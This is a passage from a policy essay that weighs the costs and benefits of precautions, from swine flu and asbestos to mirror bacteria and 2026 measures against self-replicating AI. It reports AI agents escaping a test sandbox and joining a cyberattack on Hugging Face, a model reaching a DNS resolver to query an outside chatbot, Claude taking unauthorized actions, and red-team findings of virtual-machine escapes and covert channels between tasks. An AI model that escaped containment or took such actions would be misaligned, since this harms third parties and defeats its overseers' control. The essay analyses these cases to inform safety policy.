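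The review also counts false alarms, which differ from overreactions. It lists DDT as a real risk, but that does not answer Sunstein's objection that a ban could let malaria kill more people. Acid rain was a real danger, but smaller than people feared. It had damaged some sensitive forests, mainly high-altitude spruce and fir in the eastern United States, but most forests showed no known damage at the time of the assessment that Hansen and Tickner cite.

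The review also can't show that false alarms are rarer than missed hazards. The agency's first volume of case studies covered only missed hazards. Its editors had also invited industry representatives to submit false alarms, but received no suitable examples. The two collections didn't come from a common list, so their sizes can't show how common each error is. Hansen and Tickner themselves suggest that regulators raise few false alarms because they try so hard to avoid them, even if that means missing real hazards. If so, the low number reflects a system that demands a lot of evidence before it acts. A more precautionary system would catch more hazards but also raise more false alarms, and we can't tell from the 88 cases how many more.

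### Swine flu in 1976

In January 1976, 12 soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a new strain of flu, and one died. The strain resembled the one that had killed at least 40 million people in 1918 and 1919. President Gerald Ford asked Congress for $135 million to vaccinate the whole population, saying he would rather be "ahead of the curve than behind it". About 40 million people had been vaccinated when the campaign stopped in December, after reports linked the vaccine to Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disorder. By then the authorities knew of 107 cases, six of them fatal, and the syndrome was at least five times as common among vaccinated people. No epidemic occurred. According to Hansen and Tickner, the government spent over $100 million on the campaign and probably about the same amount on the resulting lawsuits.

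The decision was more defensible than its outcome suggests. The flu pandemic of 1968 had killed about 33,000 Americans and cost the country $3.9 billion. If vaccination could have prevented half of a similar loss, spending $135 million was worthwhile as long as the chance of a pandemic was above about 7 percent. Including the cost of the lawsuits raises that threshold to only about 11 percent.

The government could instead have made the vaccine and stored it until there were clearer signs of a pandemic, as one member of the advisory committee suggested. That would have preserved most of the protection while allowing officials to learn more. The head of the Center for Disease Control believed that distributing the vaccine would then take too long, and he had some reason to, because in 1957 doctors had given only about a quarter of the doses before large outbreaks began. Even so, the committee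 never properly discussed the idea in its meeting. Officials also kept to their plan when early evidence from six British volunteers and from monkeys suggested that the virus was mild. The clearest fault was the failure to compare alternatives, which people could have recognized before they knew how the winter would turn out.

Alternatives also limited the harm from the other mistakes. Food companies that could not irradiate meat could still improve hygiene, and restrictions on one sweetener encouraged companies to develop others. False alarms had the worst side effects when officials acted on a very large scale. This is a reason to be wary of any precaution against AI replicators that would alter millions of computers at once, such as a compulsory security program.

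### Asbestos and the cost of waiting

Late action can do far more harm. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* dates the first clear and credible warning about asbestos to 1898, when a British factory inspector reported that its dust was harming workers. The Netherlands banned asbestos in 1993. The agency's 2001 volume cites a Dutch estimate that a ban in 1965, when a link to the cancer mesothelioma was plausible but unproven, would have spared about 34,000 victims and saved €19 billion in building and compensation costs.

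The estimate relies on hindsight, because everyone now knows the hazard is deadly. Regulators in 1965 also had to consider other suspected hazards that later proved minor, and a fair comparison would include the burden of acting on all of them. But regulators who were unsure about a complete ban still had other options, such as stricter dust controls and safer substitutes, which would have prevented some of the deaths.

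Waiting for proof that asbestos was deadly was dangerous because the cancers it causes typically appear decades after exposure. By the time enough people had died to prove the danger, many more had already breathed the fibers. A self-copying machine could create the same problem faster if it spread widely before anyone saw it do serious damage.

### Mirror bacteria

Scientists have since warned about mirror bacteria, a replicator that nobody can yet build. Many molecules in living things can take a left-handed or a right-handed form, each the mirror image of the other. Natural proteins use left-handed building blocks, and DNA uses right-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite form of each such molecule.

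In December 2024, 38 scientists published a warning about mirror bacteria in the journal *Science*, together with a technical report of about 300 pages. CNRS Le journal's *Alerte à la biologie miroir* describes how researchers around the world then took up the subject. The 38 scientists mainly feared that immune systems would fail to deal with the bacteria. Human immune cells normally cut up a microbe's proteins and display the pieces to trigger an immune response, but the cutting enzymes fit only the natural forms. Viruses that prey on ordinary bacteria probably could not infect mirror ones either. If the bacteria could also find food, they might spread through people, animals and plants with little to stop them. The scientists recommended that nobody create mirror organisms unless compelling new evidence showed them to be safe, and that funders not support work toward creating them.

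Some of the people giving this warning had hoped to build such cells themselves. Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota, gave up her own work on building one, which makes her warning more credible.

Mirror life still did not exist in late 2026. *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein, 2026) put its possible development 10 to 30 years away. *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?* (Cara, 2026) reported that some scientists were pushing to ban the research or restrict it heavily. *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity* (Nield, 2026) described a possible way to detect mirror organisms. Early detection would help contain a small laboratory leak, but it would do much less about bacteria that had already spread through soil, where nobody would know how to remove them.

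Hardly anyone defends building a mirror bacterium. The title of Ireland (2026), *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, quotes the biologist John Glass, who said that nearly everyone agreed. Researchers do want mirror molecules, which could make longer-lasting medicines because the body's enzymes break them down slowly. Chemists can make many of these molecules without a living mirror cell, much as Phoenix and Drexler's factory could make products without a free-living replicator. A ban on the organisms alone would therefore sacrifice little, unlike a ban on the whole field.

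The dissenters mostly object to restrictions on that wider field. Andrew Ellington, a biochemist at the University of Texas at Austin, compared a ban to outlawing the transistor for fear of cybercrime decades later. Others doubt that mirror bacteria would thrive, because most of the food they came across would have the wrong handedness. The 2024 group replied that bacteria can also live on simple nutrients that have no handedness, such as glycerol. Researchers can't settle the dispute by releasing a mirror bacterium, but they can get some evidence from experiments with ordinary bacteria on the same nutrients.

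Ireland reports that preventing mirror life is proving harder than it might seem, partly because of the ribosome, the part of a cell that builds proteins. A mirror ribosome could make large mirror proteins much more cheaply than chemists can, which would help in developing drugs, but it would also remove one of the main obstacles to making a mirror cell. Scientists who agree that nobody should build a mirror bacterium still disagree about whether anyone should build a mirror ribosome.

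## What recent precautionary measures cost and achieved

In 2026, AI companies halted training runs and the US government forced two AI models off the market. These measures give some direct evidence of what precautions against AI cost. None of them targeted replicators alone, and only some would do much to make a replicator less likely or easier to stop.

### Pauses after agents escaped

In July 2026, thousands of OpenAI's agents hacked their way out of the sandbox where the company was testing them, and hundreds joined a cyberattack on Hugging Face. According to *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026), the company discovered the attack on July 20 and moved to shut it down.

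OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company stopped research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet, then decided case by case which could resume. It also paused reinforcement learning (training in which a model practices tasks and earns rewards for success) for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Its largest planned run stayed on hold longer. The company reported "great cost and delays" to its research but gave no total.

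It did estimate one continuing cost, that of a new monitoring system that checks a model's internal activity at every token and refers suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators. The system uses roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the activity it monitors. A company that spent $100 million running models in tests and training would pay about $20 million more to monitor them, and it would keep paying after the pause ended.

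The August improvements soon proved inadequate. On September 20, a research model that should have been offline reached a DNS resolver, a service that looks up the numerical addresses of websites, while working on an information-search task. It used the resolver to send questions to a public chatbot. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand.

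OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1, abandoned the training run of the model that had escaped, and planned a new run. By November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, its most advanced training had no live internet access, and a central system could cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. If that system had been in place in September, someone who gave the order when they acknowledged the alert could have ended the run in under 19 minutes instead of nearly three hours.

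The company also had its strongest models attack the new barriers. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published in October, lists the weaknesses they found, including escapes from hardened virtual machines (simulated computers that confine a program), new paths to the internet and ways to communicate between isolated tasks. These findings are good evidence that the second pause was useful, but they are also a reason to expect more weaknesses. All of this evidence comes from the company itself.

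The September agent did not copy itself, but an agent would have to get out of its developer's network before it could spread. Containment therefore guards against replication by a company's own most capable models, but not by an open-weight model that a criminal runs.

Anthropic had also paused some training. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reported that the pause lasted several weeks and followed two incidents, one involving Claude Mythos 5. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) adds that about 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy work, while product teams stopped developing new features. Customers therefore had to wait longer for those features. The reassigned teams had to meet security criteria, which is better than a fixed end date because a pause achieves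 little if people don't use it.

### What a six-week delay buys

On November 30 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. The company wanted time to protect the model's weights better and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its developers intend. No incident had prompted the delay. Of the two goals, protecting the weights matters more for replicators, because Anthropic could not recall a stolen model any more than a published one.

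The next day the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), which estimated that this had delayed dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days.

The estimate comes from the group's computer model of AI progress, in which AI systems do more and more of the research that produces better AI systems. Forecasters can run the model with and without a precaution and compare when the simulated developers reach a given ability. The results vary widely with the assumptions, so the forecasters report the median.

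A six-week pause in pretraining would delay progress by only a few days, because researchers could still run experiments and improve the models they already have. Suppose, to use an invented figure, that the delayed model would have made their research 6 percent faster. Working without it for 42 days would then set them back by 6 percent of 42 days, or about two and a half days. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, similarly explain the modest effect of another of Amodei's proposals by noting that research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the delayed one.

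That other proposal is a waiting period before a company may use a new model to help develop the next one. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, and Anthropic is trying 14. The AI Futures Project has estimated the effects of several such measures:

| Measure | What it would delay | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic's six-week pretraining delay** | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days |
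| **A 14-day wait for every new model** | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks |
| **A 60- to 90-day wait for every new model** | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5 to 5 months |
| **A 15 percent cap on computing power for research into new capabilities** | Rapid self-improvement by AI | About a year |

A 14-day wait would have more effect than a six-week delay because it would apply again to each new AI model. Gould and Bostock estimated that it would postpone superintelligence by 37 days, but they used the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, so their result is not independent confirmation. If that forecasting model overstates how much AI can speed up its own development, all these estimates could be wrong in the same direction.

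Lifland thinks the figure of two to three days is slightly too low. The estimate also covers only when dangerous capabilities arrive, and leaves out the delay's main purpose, which is for Anthropic to have better protected its weights by then. If six weeks of work reduced the yearly chance of theft from 5 percent to 3 percent, it could be well worth doing even if it postponed nothing. The estimate also isn't specific to replication. The first small model able to spread among household devices could come from another developer and arrive on the same day with or without the delay.

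The delay does not seem to have worried investors. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading after the announcement. Amodei announced other plans at the same time, so the rise is weak evidence of how investors viewed the delay.

It is also hard to confirm that the company gave anything up. A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) asked whether Anthropic might have finished one round of pretraining and moved its computers to later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. Another commenter replied that a pretense on this scale would probably lead someone to blow the whistle.

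Larsen and Dean (2026) propose a better safeguard in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*. Companies would regularly disclose how they use their computing power, and an independent auditor would check. The cap in the table builds on this proposal. Companies could use the freed computing power to serve customers or do safety research, so they would keep some of its value. Larsen and Dean think a year's delay would probably be too short to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use that year to prepare something more durable.

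### Two models withdrawn for 19 days

On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which the company restored on July 1. An executive order issued in June called for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release, but it disclaimed any licensing requirement. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) treats the forced withdrawal and the order together as a licensing system in practice. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

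Export controls restrict who may receive a technology, usually for reasons of national security or foreign policy. The government can impose them on those grounds without showing that a model might copy itself or escape. Anthropic could not sell its best products for 19 days, and customers had to switch to other models or wait. By Kapoor and Narayanan's test, this was an extraordinary intervention. It burdened people who had done no harm, and it used export rules to achieve what the order said the government was not requiring.

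The benefit is much harder to assess. The Information reported in early November that the administration was refusing to release information about its testing framework. Without it, outsiders can't tell whether the 19 days led Anthropic to repair a dangerous flaw or only interrupted its sales.

Withdrawing a model from customers leaves it running inside the company. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July belonged to a developer that was testing them, so a ban on sales would not have prevented the attack. The withdrawal showed that a government can quickly cut off customers' access to a model that runs on its developer's servers, and restore it just as easily. This could help against a replicator that rents its model from a company, but not against one that has its own copy of the weights.

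### Limits on open-weight models

A rule against publishing the weights of capable models would affect replicators more directly than any pause in training. A replicator that no company can switch off needs a model it can run without the developer's permission, and open-weight models are the easiest to get. In all three of the 2026 replication experiments, the copies ran on open-weight models.

Such a rule can't undo releases that have already happened. Anthropic could obey the June order because it controlled access to its models. Once people have downloaded a model's weights, a public library can delete its own copy but not the copies on private drives, and anyone who kept one can publish it again. Governments could make it illegal to possess the files, but they would have to search an enormous number of computers to enforce that law.

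The benefit of a limit therefore depends on how much more dangerous the next model is than those already public. Suppose a criminal's replicator can take over 40 percent of its targets with the best published model and could take over 50 percent with a new one. Withholding the new model would prevent only the increase of 10 percentage points. A limit would be most valuable just before someone published a small model that could direct the whole copying cycle on household devices. Zhou and Freeman thought this might happen soon after the end of 2026. A limit adopted afterward would prevent far less harm while burdening users just as much.

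Many businesses would lose AI models they already rely on. On November 20 the Republican chairs of two US House committees published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. According to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (November 2026), startups and large companies choose these models because they are cheap, easy to customize and effective. Its examples include Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor.

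Without open weights, such companies would have to pay a developer for access to a closed model. A hospital might no longer be able to analyze patients' records without sending them to an outside company. Users would also be more exposed to sudden withdrawals, because an order like the one in June cannot disable a model already running on a company's own computers.

The House chairmen call the use of Chinese models a security risk and warn that removing them later would take years. They would bar the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and build up American open models instead. Acting before dependence grows is sensible if the danger is reliance on a rival country's technology. But the plan would do very little against replicators, because criminals don't need federal contracts and could use an American open-weight model just as well as a Chinese one.

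A developer could instead offer a new model through its own servers for some months before publishing the weights. If customers or researchers found a dangerous ability in that time, the developer could still withdraw the model. Otherwise, users would still get the weights, only later. But any developer who ignored this plan could still release an equally capable model that nobody could recall.

### Default passwords and security updates

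Device-security laws reduce the number of machines a replicator can enter, whichever model it uses. The United Kingdom's rules took effect on April 29, 2024, under the Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act. They ban universal default passwords on consumer devices that can connect to the internet, so each device must have its own password or let the owner choose one. Manufacturers must also tell people how to report security flaws and how long updates will continue, though the law sets no minimum period. Manufacturers that break the rules can be fined up to £10 million or 4 percent of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

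The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act covers most connected hardware and software. It entered into force in December 2024, but its requirements apply in stages. From September 11, 2026, manufacturers must report flaws that attackers are exploiting, with a first warning within 24 hours. From December 11, 2027, new products must have secure default settings and no known exploitable flaws when they go on sale. Manufacturers must then provide security updates for at least five years, unless the product's expected lifetime is shorter.

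When the European Commission proposed the law in 2022, it estimated compliance costs of up to €29 billion, about 2 percent of the affected industry's turnover. Manufacturers pay these costs first and will probably pass some of them on to buyers. The Commission also expected the law to reduce companies' losses from security incidents by €180 billion to €290 billion a year. It was promoting its own proposal, and losses from cybercrime are hard to measure. But even if manufacturers had to pay the full €29 billion every year, about a sixth of the lower estimated reduction would cover the cost.

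None of those savings depend on AI replicators. Mirai, an ordinary worm, spread through cameras and home routers in 2016 by trying about 60 common username and password combinations. *Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (Antonakakis et al., 2017) found that it infected about 600,000 devices at its peak. In October 2016, attackers used infected devices to overwhelm Dyn, a company that directed internet traffic, and many people could not reach Twitter or Netflix for hours. The worm's author had already published its code, and others have been adapting it ever since.

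The owners of the infected cameras had little reason to notice the infection, because the cameras still worked and other people suffered the damage. Buyers therefore don't press manufacturers enough to fix such flaws, which is a strong argument for a law. In the formula *p* × *e* × *H*, the probability that AI replicators will spread is disputed, but ordinary worms already attack these devices every day. The British password rule is almost certainly worthwhile as protection against those worms alone, since giving each device a different password costs very little. The European law is probably worthwhile too, but it requires much more of manufacturers, and its main requirements haven't taken effect yet.

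Both laws have large gaps. They apply mainly to new products, so old devices stay in use until their owners replace them. If owners replaced 15 percent of their remaining old devices each year, 44 percent would still be in use after five years. The British rules also exempt most laptops and desktop computers, which can run a language model far better than the devices the rules cover, such as smart doorbells.

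Off-brand products are even harder to control. In 2025 the security company HUMAN described BadBox 2.0, a criminal network of more than a million cheap Android devices, including TV boxes like those in Zhou and Freeman's study. Some came with malicious software already installed. A regulator can fine a well-known brand, but an anonymous seller on an online marketplace can close its account and open another.

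A unique password also gives less protection against an adaptive worm than it would have against Mirai, because the adaptive worm can search for another weakness. In its October policy proposals, OpenAI also called on governments to address insecure software, weak access controls and underfunded maintenance. It described the present as a "defender's window", a brief period in which AI may help defenders more than attackers.

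### Whether restraint only shifts the lead

A developer that stops may fall behind one that doesn't. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which says that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing down together.

Amodei calls Anthropic's six-week delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But the AI Futures Project estimates that the delay sets back Anthropic's research by only two or three days. If that is right, it weakens both the claim that the delay makes the world much safer and the objection that it gives a rival the technical lead. Anthropic may still lose sales if a rival releases a better model first.

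The objection is more serious for longer pauses, particularly with respect to China. Amodei puts the American lead at no more than 6 to 12 months in most cases and says that authoritarian states must not build the most powerful AI first. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, reply that an American slowdown would slow Chinese companies too. The American models they could distill, by training their own models on the answers, would be less capable, and the American technology they could steal would be less valuable.

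This reply weakens the objection but does not remove it. If half of Chinese progress depended on American models, a one-year American pause would slow China by about six months and shrink the American lead by about six months. Lifland accepts that making the risk very small would require a slowdown of many years, far longer than any American lead, and therefore wants an international agreement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to restrain China. The argument about China is therefore much stronger against a pause of several years than against one of several weeks.

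Coordination among the companies would answer the objection at home, but it creates a legal problem. On September 18, 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders formed an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting slower development (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, September 2026). Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, said safety work need not wait for one.

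The plaintiffs' worry is reasonable, because companies that agree to hold back better products can harm their customers, even if they say they are doing it for safety. But a company can publicly support a slowdown without agreeing to one, and it can pause on its own without breaking antitrust law. A law that bound every developer would avoid most of the problem, because none would need a promise from its rivals. In the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026), most of the antitrust experts who responded opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

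Countries can coordinate in some ways without slowing their research or giving up a lead. For example, Amodei notes that the White House has taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A replicator can cross borders within hours, so early warning could help both countries.

The objection that precaution hurts a country's competitiveness is strongest against national limits on open-weight models. If only the United States banned their publication, American businesses would lose American open models, but criminals could still download Chinese ones. The objection hardly applies to device security, because requiring safer TV boxes does not make a country fall behind in AI. Safer devices also protect neighboring countries, because a replicator has fewer machines from which to attack them.

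The table compares the measures by what they cost and how well they have worked.

| Measure | Hazard it addresses | Cost | Who bears it | Can it be undone? | Evidence that it works |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI's September pause** | Escape by its own models during testing | 11 days and an abandoned training run | OpenAI, and customers who wait | Yes, though the lost time is gone | Moderate: tests found further holes, but the evidence is OpenAI's own |
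| **Anthropic's six-week delay** | Theft of weights and misaligned models | At least six weeks | Anthropic, and customers who wait | Yes, though the lost time is gone | Weak so far: two to three days' postponement, and no measure yet of better security |
| **Forced withdrawal of two models** | National security risks from access to the models | 19 days without the models | Anthropic and its customers | Yes, the models returned on July 1 | Little public evidence of benefit |
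| **Limits on open-weight models** | Replicators and other misuse that no developer can switch off | Loss of cheap, adaptable and private models | Businesses, researchers and smaller developers | The rule can be, but publication cannot | Untested: no effect on models already public, and little if other countries still publish |
| **Device-security laws** | Worms of every kind | Up to €29 billion for the EU law, much less per device for the UK password rule | Manufacturers, then buyers | Mostly | Good reason to expect a benefit, but large gaps in coverage |
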